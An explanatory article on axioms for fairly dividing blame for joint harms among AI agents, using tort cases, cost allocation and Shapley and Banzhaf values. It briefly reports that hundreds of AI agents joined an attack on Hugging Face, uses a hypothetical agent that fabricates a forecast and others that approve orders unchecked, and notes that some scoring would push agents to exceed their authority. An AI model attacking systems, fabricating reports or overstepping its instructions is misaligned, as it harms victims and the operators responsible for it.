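# Fairness axioms for dividing blame among AI agents, and which of them conflict

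## What it means to divide blame for a joint harm

Dividing blame for a joint harm means deciding how much of the harm each agent must answer for when several agents caused it together. This question is old in tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, but newer for AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions with little supervision and often work in teams. In both settings, researchers have used cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide the gains or costs its members produce together. They state conditions, called axioms, that a fair division should meet, and ask which formulas meet them. Some of these axioms are incompatible, so no formula can meet them all.

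Assessing each agent separately often fails to capture blame for a joint harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish die. Each believes that at least 10 others will very probably overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die. A natural measure of one person's blame is how much their act raised the probability of the harm, reduced if acting otherwise would have required a sacrifice. Every fisherman scores close to zero, since the other 99 would have killed the fish without him. Yet the group is plainly to blame, because the fish would have survived if 91 of them had held back. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the group's blame first, allowing for how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and only then divide it among individuals.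 On this account, fishermen bear little blame if they have no common language and a good deal if they could easily have agreed on a limit.

The one-at-a-time test can also count the same harm twice. Suppose one AI agent drafts a faulty payment and a second approves it without checking. Had either done its job, no money would have gone missing, so each scores 100 per cent and the total is 200 per cent. In the fishermen's case, more agents misbehave than the harm requires. Lawyers call this overdetermination, and Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* treats such cases as cooperative games too. Joint harms can involve many agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as reported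 in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### What a share of blame can be

A share of blame may be only a score. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams of agents that make a series of decisions towards a common goal. They compare the expected result of the team's actual behaviour with the best expected result it could have achieved, and give each agent a score for its part in the shortfall. The score carries no penalty, but a developer can use it to decide which agent to repair.

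A share of blame can also be a penalty in training. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a higher numerical reward for good results than for bad ones, and its behaviour shifts accordingly. With several agents, the developer has to decide how much of the team's reward or loss to pass on to each, a task known as credit assignment. Credit assignment is meant to help agents learn with less data and computation, and a training signal can do this without being fair or interpretable. Triantafyllou and colleagues distinguish it from blame, which they want to be a fair evaluation of each agent's contribution that people can interpret.

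AI agents own no assets, so a payment charged to an agent falls on a person or a firm, such as the company that runs it, the company that developed it, or perhaps the user who gave it instructions. A firm that operates three agents pays the sum of their shares. If the agents belong to different firms, the formula for dividing blame among them also determines how much each firm pays. If one firm runs all the agents, the split does not change what anyone pays, though the firm may still want the scores to find out what to retrain.

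### What the victim may claim, and how the others settle up

How much the victim can collect from each wrongdoer is a separate question from how the wrongdoers split the damages among themselves. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) sets out the main legal arrangements. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. Under joint liability, each owes the full amount and has no claim against the others. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, who can then recover the others' contributions from them. If a wrongdoer goes bankrupt, the victim loses that wrongdoer's share under several liability, whereas the solvent wrongdoers cover it under joint and several liability. Several liability and joint and several liability both need a rule for setting the shares.

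*Webb v Barclays Bank*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2001, has both stages. Mrs Webb worked for the bank and had a leg weakened by childhood polio. She fell on a forecourt that the bank had negligently failed to maintain. The hospital trust that treated her then negligently advised an amputation above the knee, and she accepted. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank pay all of the first sum and 25 per cent of the second, and the trust pay the remaining 75 per cent. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006, and Mrs Webb's compensation stayed the same.

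European law on defective products has the same two-stage structure. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A manufacturer must be a natural or legal person, so a victim cannot claim against an AI agent itself. When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer does not owe less because a third party contributed to the damage, for instance by exploiting a security flaw, but the victim's own fault can reduce the claim. Under Article 14, a business that has paid may seek recourse from the others "in accordance with national law". The Directive therefore settles whom the victim can sue but gives no formula for dividing the payment among the liable businesses. It does let a manufacturer that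 builds in a small software firm's component agree with the firm in advance not to seek recourse from it.

The Directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but only for natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. If an AI agent destroyed a company's business records, the company would have to sue under some other law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the legislation, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

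### How dividing costs became a branch of game theory

Tijs and Driessen trace several methods for splitting such a bill to the engineers and economists of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that was building dams in the 1930s. The same dam served flood control, navigation and electric power, so no one could say which part of it belonged to which purpose.

*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1980) illustrates the difficulty with three towns that need water. Separate waterworks would cost them $6.5 million, $4.2 million and $1.5 million. A shared system would cost $10.6 million, which saves $1.6 million. Dividing the bill by population or by water use would charge the largest town more than the $6.5 million it would pay alone, though both methods look fair. The same reasoning applies to groups. The two larger towns could build together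 for $10.3 million, so they have reason to refuse any plan that charges them more than that in total. Ransmeier stated this principle for the Tennessee Valley projects in 1942, about a decade before game theorists defined the core, the set of divisions that no group has grounds to reject.

In the preface to the handbook *Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) identifies two features of the typical cost allocation problem. The shares must add up to exactly the total cost, and there is no objective basis for tracing parts of the cost to particular users. A joint harm has both features when the victim is to receive full compensation and no more. Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility Based Allocation of cartel damages*, accordingly hold that the reasoning behind dividing the costs of joint ventures applies at least as well to compensation claims.

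The analogy is imperfect. Towns usually save money by joining together, while wrongdoers often do more damage together than apart, so the inequalities change direction. A town should pay at most what it would cost to serve alone, whereas a wrongdoer should be held responsible for at least the harm it would have caused alone. Young and colleagues argue that costs should be divided fairly because towns might otherwise refuse to cooperate, but wrongdoers cannot withdraw from a harm already done. Their other reason, that nobody should subsidise anybody else, holds even where cooperation is compulsory. It also applies to blame, because if a wrongdoer were held responsible for less than the harm it would have caused alone, the others would be blamed for damage in which they had no part.

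Some accountants and economists have concluded that no division of joint costs is economically justifiable. They are right that the facts of production do not determine one. But someone still has to pay for a dam, and a court that finds two parties negligent must still decide who pays for the harm.

### Coalitions, allocation rules and axioms

A coalition is any subset of the agents involved, including a single agent or all of them, and its members may never have communicated. A division starts from a harm game, a table that gives, for every coalition S, the harm D(S) that would have occurred if only its members had been at fault. In *Webb*, D(bank) is £53,945, because the fall would have happened even without the trust's fault. D(trust) is zero, because without the fall there would have been no patient to advise. D(bank and trust) is £165,953, and D of the empty coalition is zero. An earlier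 work, *How to share joint liability* (2013), also treats court judgments as divisions in a game of this kind.

With n agents the table has 2ⁿ entries, or more than a million for 20 agents. Filling it in requires judgements about events that never happened. Shubik warned that such tables leave out differences in what the parties knew, the order in which they moved and the threats they could make.

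An allocation rule is a formula that turns the table into a share for every agent. Equal division is the simplest, and in *Webb* it would charge each party £82,976.50. If we add an ambulance service that did nothing wrong and made no difference to the harm, equal division charges it a third of the total, about £55,318. Most people would reject the rule because they think an agent that makes no difference should pay nothing, and this principle is an axiom. The axiomatic method turns such reasons into exact conditions and applies them to all cases at once. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the method to law, turning everyday demands, such as that the division should not depend on the unit of account, into mathematical conditions.

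The main axioms are these.

| Axiom | In everyday words |
|---|---|
| Full allocation | The shares add up to exactly the harm to be divided. |
| Symmetry | Two agents whose effect on every coalition is the same get the same share. |
| Null player axiom | An agent that makes no difference to any coalition gets no share. |
| Contribution monotonicity | If an agent adds at least as much harm to every coalition in one case as in another, its share is at least as large. |
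| Coalitional monotonicity | If only one coalition's harm rises, no member of it gets a smaller share. |
| Core condition | No coalition pays less than the harm it would have caused alone. |
| Consistency | Once some agents have settled their shares, applying the rule to the rest leaves the remaining shares unchanged. |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent that changes its behaviour so that the joint result is no worse does not get more blame. |

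Game theorists call full allocation "efficiency", though it has nothing to do with avoiding waste. Young proposes an empirical test of any such principle, which is whether parties with different interests would find it compelling enough to voluntarily agree to apply it. Most of these principles would pass individually, but that is a weak test. A useless rule that gives every agent a share of zero satisfies every condition that Triantafyllou and colleagues list for known behaviour except full allocation.

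Some sets of axioms allow exactly one rule for dividing blame. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies full allocation, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together. It assigns each agent the harm that agent adds, averaged over all orders in which the agents could be added. For some other sets, no rule satisfies every axiom, so someone has to decide which one to give up.

### Explaining, treating fairly and deterring

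That decision depends on the purpose of the division. An allocation can explain how a harm happened, treat the parties fairly afterwards, or deter future harm, and the *Webb* figures differ for each purpose.

| Purpose | Bank | Hospital trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining: shares follow causation alone | £109,949 | £56,004 | £165,953 |
| Treating fairly: shares also reflect fault, as the court ruled | £81,947 | £84,006 | £165,953 |
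| Deterring: each pays for the harm its own care would have prevented | £165,953 | £112,008 | £277,961 |

The amputation required both the fall and the bad advice, so the bank and the trust had the same causal role in it. The Shapley value therefore splits that part of the harm equally between them. The court thought the trust was much more at fault and assigned 25 per cent to the bank and 75 per cent to the trust. Ferey and Dehez see no contradiction. They note that symmetry requires a prior judgement about which agents count as equal, and a judge may hold that two parties with the same causal role differ in culpability. But weighting by culpability could obscure the causal information that someone debugging a team of AI agents wants.

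Deterrence aims to influence future precautions. A party that weighs the price of a precaution against what it would otherwise have to pay will choose least-cost care, the level that minimises the total cost of precautions and harm, if it is charged for all the harm its precaution would avert. A sound forecourt would have averted all of Mrs Webb's harm, and sound medical advice would have averted the amputation, so the two charges overlap and together exceed her loss by £112,008. Ferey and Dehez accept that least-cost care may require such charges, but object that the parties would then pay for more than they had caused. Theodore Groves found a related conflict inside firms, in a result included in Young's handbook. He showed that no method that divides the cost of a shared service exactly among a firm's divisions can also induce them to report their true demand for it and so bring about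 the best level of service.

The purposes do not always conflict. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) proves that the Shapley value gives optimal incentives when the injurers act simultaneously, though in *Webb* they acted one after the other. Where the purposes do conflict, Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing the division with the best incentives from those that no group can reject. In *Webb*, those divisions have the trust paying between nothing and £112,008 and the bank paying the rest. Because the total is fixed, the bank pays the full £165,953 only if the trust pays nothing for the amputation it advised.

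## How much harm each group of agents could have caused or prevented

### A faulty purchase order

To see how an incident becomes a harm game, suppose a company runs three AI agents. Research agent A reports a made-up forecast that demand for a component is about to double. Purchasing agent B should check such forecasts, but it orders two batches of the component without doing so. Review agent C should read every order, but it approves this one unread. The first batch ships at once, and the second ships only after C's approval. The extra demand never comes, and the company loses $120,000: $30,000 in rent for a warehouse it leased as soon as it had A's forecast, $60,000 for the first batch and $30,000 for the second.

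D(S) is what the company would have lost, in thousands of dollars, if only the agents in S had been at fault. D(A) is 30 because B would have checked the forecast and ordered nothing, so the company would have lost only the rent. If A and B are at fault but C does its job, the first batch ships and C stops the second, so D(AB) is 90. If A and C are at fault, B places no order and C has nothing to approve, so D(AC) is 30. D(ABC) is the actual loss of 120. Groups that don't include A cause no harm, because an unchecked order does no damage when the forecast behind it is true.

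So 30 of the loss required only A's fault, 60 required faults by both A and B, and the remaining 30 required faults by all three. Ferey and Dehez model this kind of successive causation with "sequential liability games". In *How to share joint liability*, the counterpart of D(S) is the "potential damage" of a set of wrongdoers.

### Harm caused and harm avoidable

One can also ask how much harm a coalition could have prevented. This is its avoidable harm: how much less harm there would have been had its members behaved well while the others behaved as they did. If N stands for all the agents, the formula is

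D\*(S) = D(N) − D(N without S).

For A this gives 120 − D(BC) = 120, since a true forecast would have prevented the whole loss. For B it gives 120 − D(AC) = 90, and for C it gives 120 − D(AB) = 30.

| Coalition S | Harm if only S is at fault, D(S) | Avoidable harm, D\*(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 30 | 120 |
| B | 0 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 30 |
| A and B | 90 | 120 |
| A and C | 30 | 120 |
| B and C | 0 | 90 |
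| A, B and C | 120 | 120 |

Mathematicians call the two games duals, because applying the same formula to the second column gives back the first. For example, 120 − D\*(C) = 90, which is D(AB). Both columns use the same eight imagined versions of the incident, but the first labels each version by the agents at fault and the second by the agents who behaved well. An agent adds the same amount to D in one joining order as it adds to D\* in the reverse order. C adds 30 to D if it joins last, after A and B, and 30 to D\* if it joins first. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so it is the same for both games.

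The figures for single agents are very different, however. The harms that the three would have caused alone add up to 30, a quarter of the loss. Their avoidable harms add up to 240, twice the loss, because of the same double counting as in the faulty payment case. Since neither total equals 120, neither set of figures divides the loss among the agents.

The same thing happens in experiments. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that reruns an AI agent's failed task to find which steps caused the failure. The players in this game are steps instead of agents. The program keeps the steps in S as they happened, has the same agent redo the others many times, and records how often the result is bad. Shah tested it on an artificial process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each step, when redone, goes wrong 30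 per cent of the time. The chance of failure is therefore 1 if both steps stay as they were, 0.3 if one does, and 0.09 if neither does. Each step appears to add 0.7 if the other is left as it was, for a total of 1.4, but only 0.21 if the other is redone, for a total of 0.42.

Avoidable harm is usually easier to work out when an investigator wants just one figure per agent. They can find D\*(C) by changing only C's behaviour in the record, whereas finding D(C) also requires them to imagine A and B behaving differently.

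### Groups that would have had to agree first

B and C could each have done their jobs without talking to anyone. The 100 fishermen could not have saved their fish that way, and Friedenberg and Halpern build the difficulty of coordinating into the table itself. They consider every attempt at coordination that a group could have made and calculate

group blame = (p − q) × (K − c) / K.

Here p is the probability of the harm as things stood, q is its probability after the attempt, and c is the attempt's extra cost. If the attempt would not have lowered the probability, the first factor is zero. The larger K is, the less a given cost reduces the blame. The group's blame is the highest value among its possible attempts. Repeating the calculation for every subset of agents produces a table of avoidable harm, discounted for cost.

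Suppose the fish had a 95 per cent chance of dying out, and a system of fines would have cut this to 15 per cent. If K is 1,000 and the fines would have cost 100 to organise, the fishermen's group blame is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the lack of a common language would have raised the cost to 950, their group blame is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If a few powerful fishermen could have imposed the fines by themselves, that smaller group is blameworthy too. A larger group never gets less blame than a smaller one inside it, because it could have done whatever the smaller one could.

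In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's cases, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four yes votes. Everyone thinks it should pass, but it fails because five members vote no. One of the five had believed that each of the other six was 60 per cent likely to vote yes, and that any n members could use social pressure to raise everybody's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n. By her estimates, pressure from all seven would have cost 700 and raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.453, from about 54 per cent to almost 100 per cent, even if she still voted no. The published group blame of 0.390 matches K = 5,000, since 0.453 × (1 − 700/5,000) = 0.390.

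If pressure costs 150 per member instead of 100, group blame falls to 0.361. The best attempt then involves only six members, because a seventh would add more to the cost than to the result. At the original cost, doubling K to 10,000 would raise group blame to about 0.42. Group blame therefore depends somewhat on K, which the facts of the vote don't determine.

Beliefs have a larger effect in this case. If the member had thought the others were only 40 per cent likely to vote yes, group blame would be 0.560, because the group would have had more reason to act. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use. They suggest that it may sometimes be right to use the beliefs a person ought to have had, since a drunk driver who sincerely thought it was safe to drive is still to blame.

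Friedenberg and Halpern also attach a cost directly to each result that coordination could have produced, rather than modelling how people would have coordinated. They think a full model may be prohibitively difficult to build, because it would have to include lobbying for a new law, installing sensors on boats and many other possibilities. Their shortcut makes the formula usable, but the assessor has to supply the costs, which are the numbers most open to dispute.

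### Letting the coalition or the others do their best

For each coalition, Triantafyllou and colleagues keep everyone else's behaviour fixed and calculate the best that the coalition's members could have done together. The improvement in the team's expected result is the coalition's marginal inefficiency, which is their version of avoidable harm. The calculation leaves out how difficult it would have been for the members to agree.

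One of their tests resembles the fishermen's case. Four agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In one version, the team succeeds if the agents that choose a certain action have a combined weight of at least 7. None of them chooses it, so the team fails. No agent could have prevented this alone, so each has a marginal inefficiency of zero. The agents with weights 3 and 4 are the only pair that could have prevented it, so the pair's marginal inefficiency equals the team's whole shortfall.

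In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) instead keep the coalition's behaviour fixed and let everyone outside it do whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. A car that brakes can still fail to stop, with a probability of 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second.

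| Coalition | Chance of a crash if the coalition does not brake and any other car does | Reduction in the chance of a crash if the coalition had braked |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars | 1 | 0.88 |
| First car | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second car | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither car | 0.12 | 0 |

The middle column is Mu and Najib's game. Its entry for the first car is 0.6, the chance that the second car would have slid into the junction despite braking. The last entry is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the chance that both cars brake and both fail to stop. The snow alone accounts for that much of the risk, so Mu and Najib treat only 0.88 as attributable to the cars. Subtracting 0.12 from every entry gives a harm game in which the empty coalition causes nothing. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, every entry would have been 0.12 and no blame would have fallen on either car.

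The right-hand column shows the values from Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition for the same junction. The first car could have cut the chance of a crash from 1 to 0.2, and the second from 1 to 0.6. The two constructions are duals whenever they measure the same harm. One lets the coalition do its best while the other agents act as they did, and the other swaps these roles. A researcher who has the values from one can therefore calculate those from the other by subtraction.

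Both cars did the same thing, but the first could have prevented twice as much harm because it could stop more reliably. If the second car had been able to stop every time, its avoidable harm would have been 1, which is more than the first car's. Under this approach, improving an agent's abilities increases the harm it is held responsible for when it does not use them.

### Choosing the baseline

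All these tables compare what agents did with a baseline, which is something else they might have done. In the purchase order, the baseline was due care, meaning that each agent does its job properly. Triantafyllou and colleagues, and Mu and Najib, use the best possible act as the baseline.

An agent's best possible act can prevent much more harm than due care would. Suppose C could also have cancelled the first batch, although its instructions covered only the second. Due care by C would have saved 30, but its best possible act would have saved 90. If D(AB) is calculated from C's best possible act instead of due care, it falls from 90 to 30, because C then cancels both batches.

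| Coalition | D(S), others take due care | D(S), others take their best possible act |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 90 | 30 |
| A and C | 30 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 120 | 120 |
| Any coalition without A | 0 | 0 |

B makes more difference than C when the baseline is due care. If the baseline is instead the best possible act, B and C have the same effect on every coalition, so the symmetry axiom, which does not apply to them under due care, requires equal shares. The facts of the incident and the axioms are the same in both cases, so the different result comes entirely from the baseline.

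Competition law offers a baseline close to due care. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2021) defines the harm of a group of firms as the overcharge that customers would have paid if only those firms had colluded and the rest had competed for profit. A firm could have lowered prices further by selling at a loss, but the law does not expect it to. A single firm cannot form a cartel, so the harm of each firm alone is zero. In a cartel of two, each firm could have prevented the entire overcharge by refusing to join. The paper suggests estimating the harm of other groups with the simulations that competition authorities already use to predict the effects of mergers.

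Researchers testing teams of AI agents often use absence as the baseline, removing an agent to see how the others manage. Absence is a poor substitute for good behaviour because the result depends on how the system treats a missing agent, not on how the agent behaves. Removing C saves nothing if the company's software ships orders that nobody has reviewed, but saves 30 if the software holds them back.

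In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of "reference state", the alternative that takes an agent's place, affects how evenly importance is spread across a team. They compared several reference states, including removing the agent, keeping its role but running it on a different language model, and improving its instructions. They scored evenness from 0, where one agent has all the importance, to 1, where all agents have equal amounts. For teams with a coordinator on PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, the score was 0.58 for removal, 0.93 for a different model and 0.81 for improved instructions. Removal concentrated importance on agents that the team could not run without, while changing an agent's model or instructions left the team's structure intact.

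Shah's program uses another baseline, a fresh attempt by the same agent. If C catches half of all bad orders, its fresh attempts would save 15 on average. If it never catches any, they would save nothing, and C would seem to have made no difference. This baseline works well for finding unlucky lapses, but under it an agent that makes the same mistake every time gets no blame.

Which baseline is best depends on what the shares are for. An engineer deciding whether to change an agent's model should use the new model as the baseline. Lu and colleagues found that scores based on improving instructions were better than scores based on removing agents for choosing which agents' instructions to improve. For liability, due care is usually more suitable because it compares agents with a standard that someone could have held them to. However, many tasks that AI agents perform don't have a written standard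 yet.

The harm also has to be specific. Napel and Welter imagine cement plants spaced evenly around a lake, all of them in a cartel. The southern plant's membership raised prices more than the northern plant's did for a builder on the southern shore, but less for a builder on the northern shore. Each customer's loss therefore needs its own table. An AI agent's model can likewise help its team on one measure and hurt it on another. When Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind the "Specialist" in a team of AI agents that gives medical advice, the team's diagnostic accuracy fell slightly, but its score for ethical reasoning rose by 0.06, more than when they replaced any other agent's model.

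### Breaking a rule without changing the outcome

A harm game contains only outcomes, so it can leave out that an agent broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two drivers who collide at a junction while both are below the speed limit. The second driver ignores a stop sign but could not have prevented the crash. The first driver would probably have avoided it by speeding. Judging by outcomes puts more blame on the first driver, although only the second broke the law.

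In reply, Triantafyllou and colleagues defend judging by outcomes because it gives clear and practical guidance, at least when one can estimate what would otherwise have happened. They add that strict rule-following also has problems, since avoiding a crash may matter more than obeying a speed limit. They offer their approach as an addition to rule-based judgements.

This is a reasonable defence of looking at outcomes, but it does not justify blaming a law-abiding driver for not speeding. That blame results from the choice of baseline. Suppose the chance of a crash was 0.9 and speeding would have cut it to 0.1. If the baseline is the best possible act, the first driver's avoidable harm is 0.8 and the second's is zero. If the baseline is due care, speeding is not an option and both figures are zero. Friedenberg and Halpern's formula can give an answer in between, because it counts the dangers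 of speeding as a cost. If that cost were 750 and K were 1,000, the first driver's figure would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

C could have cancelled the first batch only by going beyond its instructions, so if its score is based on the best possible act, it receives blame for staying within them. Training agents on such scores would encourage them to exceed their authority whenever that seemed likely to help.

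Due care protects the first driver from blame, but it also gives the second driver none for ignoring the stop sign, because in this example the breach made no difference to the crash. Napel and Welter would reach the same result from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which they adopt. In that account, a person is responsible for a harm only if they were at fault, their act caused the harm, and the faulty part of the act was relevant to causing it. The first driver was not at fault, and the second driver's fault did not cause the crash.

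In other cases the breach does contribute to the harm, and its seriousness may matter. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that courts may consider how far each party departed from a legal norm. Their definition leaves this out, and they hope to study it later. A harm game does not include that information either, so a court has to consider it separately. The court can also fine the second driver for ignoring the sign without blaming that driver for any of the crash.

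## Whether all of the harm must be allocated

Full allocation requires the agents' shares to add up to exactly the harm. If b(i) is the share of agent i, the condition is

b(1) + b(2) + … + b(n) = D(N).

A weaker condition, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call "validity", requires only that the total blame not exceed D(N), so part of the harm may go unassigned. Both conditions apply after subtracting any harm that would have occurred without anyone's fault, such as the risk from the snow alone at the junction.

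How much the total matters depends on what the shares are for. If the shares are damages, a total above the harm overpays the victim or leaves a surplus, and a total below it leaves the victim with part of the loss. Shares used only to decide which agent to repair can add up to any total. So can training penalties, although Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming agents too little can encourage bad behaviour.

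### Charging each agent its own avoidable harm

One simple rule violates full allocation by charging each agent its own avoidable harm, D\*(i). For the faulty purchase order, A pays $120,000, B pays $90,000 and C pays $30,000, so the rule collects twice the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the rule still satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and contribution monotonicity. It also satisfies performance monotonicity, which no rule can satisfy together with full allocation, symmetry and the null player axiom.

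Halving the three charges, to $60,000, $45,000 and $15,000, restores the total but makes each agent's share depend on harm in which it had no part. Suppose the warehouse rent had been $60,000 instead of $30,000, for a total loss of $150,000. The avoidable harms of B and C would still be $90,000 and $30,000, because only A's fault led to the lease. A's would rise to $150,000, and the three would add up to $270,000. Scaling them down to $150,000 would charge B $50,000 and C about $16,700. Both would pay more because of a cost that A alone had caused, which violates contribution monotonicity. Scaling also cannot allocate any of the harm when every agent's avoidable harm is zero, as it is for the 100 fishermen.

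### The Banzhaf index

The lawyer John Banzhaf devised his index in the 1960s to measure voting power. Applied to blame, it is the harm an agent adds to a coalition of the others, averaged over all such coalitions:

b(i) = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ × the sum of [D(S with i) − D(S)] over all coalitions S that leave out i.

In the purchase order, C adds 30 to the coalition of A and B and nothing to the other three coalitions it could join, so its share is 30/4 = 7.5. A adds 30, 90, 30 and 120 to the four coalitions it could join, so its share is 67.5. B's share is 37.5. The shares total 112.5, which leaves $7,500 of the loss unallocated.

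The shortfall comes from the second batch, which cost $30,000 and shipped only because all three agents were at fault. Of the four possible coalitions of the other agents, each agent adds that cost only to the one containing both. Each therefore bears a quarter of the cost, and the last quarter is left unallocated. The Shapley value allocates the full cost because it averages over joining orders instead of coalitions.

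The index, like own avoidable harm, satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and contribution monotonicity. Young's theorem implies that the Shapley value is the only rule with these properties that also satisfies full allocation.

### How the totals change with the number of agents needed

Suppose four AI agents can each vote to halt a faulty software update, and the update stops only if at least m of them do. None of them votes, so the update goes ahead and causes one unit of harm.

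If m is 1, any agent could have prevented all the harm, so the own-avoidable-harm rule charges each of them 1. If m is 2 or more, one extra vote would have changed nothing, so the rule charges nobody. Under the Banzhaf index, an agent makes a difference only when added to a coalition of exactly m − 1 others. Of the eight coalitions of the other three agents, one has no members, three have one, three have two and one has three. Each agent's share is therefore 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 when m is 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

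| Agents needed to prevent the harm | Total under own avoidable harm | Total under the Banzhaf index | Banzhaf total when the agents have unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value would charge each voting agent a quarter of the harm in every row.

The last column covers Triantafyllou and colleagues' test with agents of weights 1 to 4. Its thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10 take at least one, two, three and four agents to reach, and the totals shown follow from the weights. As in the published results, own avoidable harm over-allocates when one agent is enough, and the Banzhaf index over-allocates when the task takes two. The index no longer over-allocates at a threshold of 9, because the agent with weight 1 then makes no difference to any coalition. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and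 colleagues propose as a compromise, never over-allocates, but its total also shrinks as the task requires more agents.

In large groups, the Banzhaf shares can add up to far less or far more than the harm. Saving the fish required 91 of the 100 fishermen to hold back, and their shares add up to less than a trillionth of the harm. If 51 had been enough, the shares would add up to about eight times the harm. Either total would be hard to justify as the damages owed.

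### Harm for which nobody seems responsible

Another objection to full allocation is that sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm, so any division blames someone unjustly. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap or a responsibility void. The usual argument starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt formulated this principle, and criticised it, in 1969. Many computer scientists interpret it strictly, holding an agent responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did.

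*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the result with two factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

| What happens | Who is responsible if both decide at once | Who is responsible if B decides after seeing A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only A dumps | Nobody | Nobody |
| Only B dumps | Nobody | B |
| Both dump | Nobody | Nobody |

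When the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, since the other might dump. If B decides second and sees that A has not dumped, B can guarantee that they survive, so B is responsible if it dumps.

The first row is a good reason to doubt the strict test. A killed the fish and B did nothing, yet A is not to blame under the test because B could have dumped too. Avoidable harm is a more sensible measure here because it is calculated with B's actual behaviour held fixed, which makes A answerable for all of the harm. When both factories dump, each one's avoidable harm is zero, but the harm can still be divided. The two factories have the same effect on every coalition, so under symmetry and full allocation each is allocated half.

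If each factory has only 10 kg, the fish die only when both dump. Each factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival by not dumping, so both are fully responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025) call this diffusion in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, and consider it a defect because each factory can blame the other. Own avoidable harm allocates twice the harm in this case, but none of it when both factories dump 20 kg. Gaps are therefore closely related to under-allocation, and diffusion to over-allocation.

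Making agents act in a set order sometimes closes a responsibility gap. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles independently choose red, white and blue, and the judges disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann had chosen last, she could have matched either man, so she alone would have been responsible. But an order does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have saved the prisoner without the governor's agreement, so neither is responsible.

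*Higher-Order Responsibility* addresses such cases by assigning responsibility for the gap itself. When A decides first, it can ensure that somebody will be responsible if the fish die, because if A does not dump and B does, B is responsible. If A dumps, it is therefore responsible for the gap, which is called second-order responsibility. With a third factory, third-order responsibility may be needed, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a known order, at least one is responsible at some order up to n. This guarantees that someone can be held responsible, but it doesn't give a fair division. When both factories dump, only A has second-order responsibility, although B released just as much pollutant and the two are symmetric in the harm game.

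### Making sure that somebody is always responsible

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) use a weaker test of responsibility and ask what it would take to rule out voids. They define a person as responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person's act was a necessary part of some set of actual acts that was sufficient for that feature, and the person had another option with a lower probability of contributing in this way. Both factories with 20 kg meet these conditions if they dump, so the gap disappears. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they had already argued that other philosophers were too quick to infer shortfalls in individual responsibility.

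Some voids remain even under this test. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places. If each friend was equally likely to go to either place, neither could have improved their chance of meeting by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for the failure.

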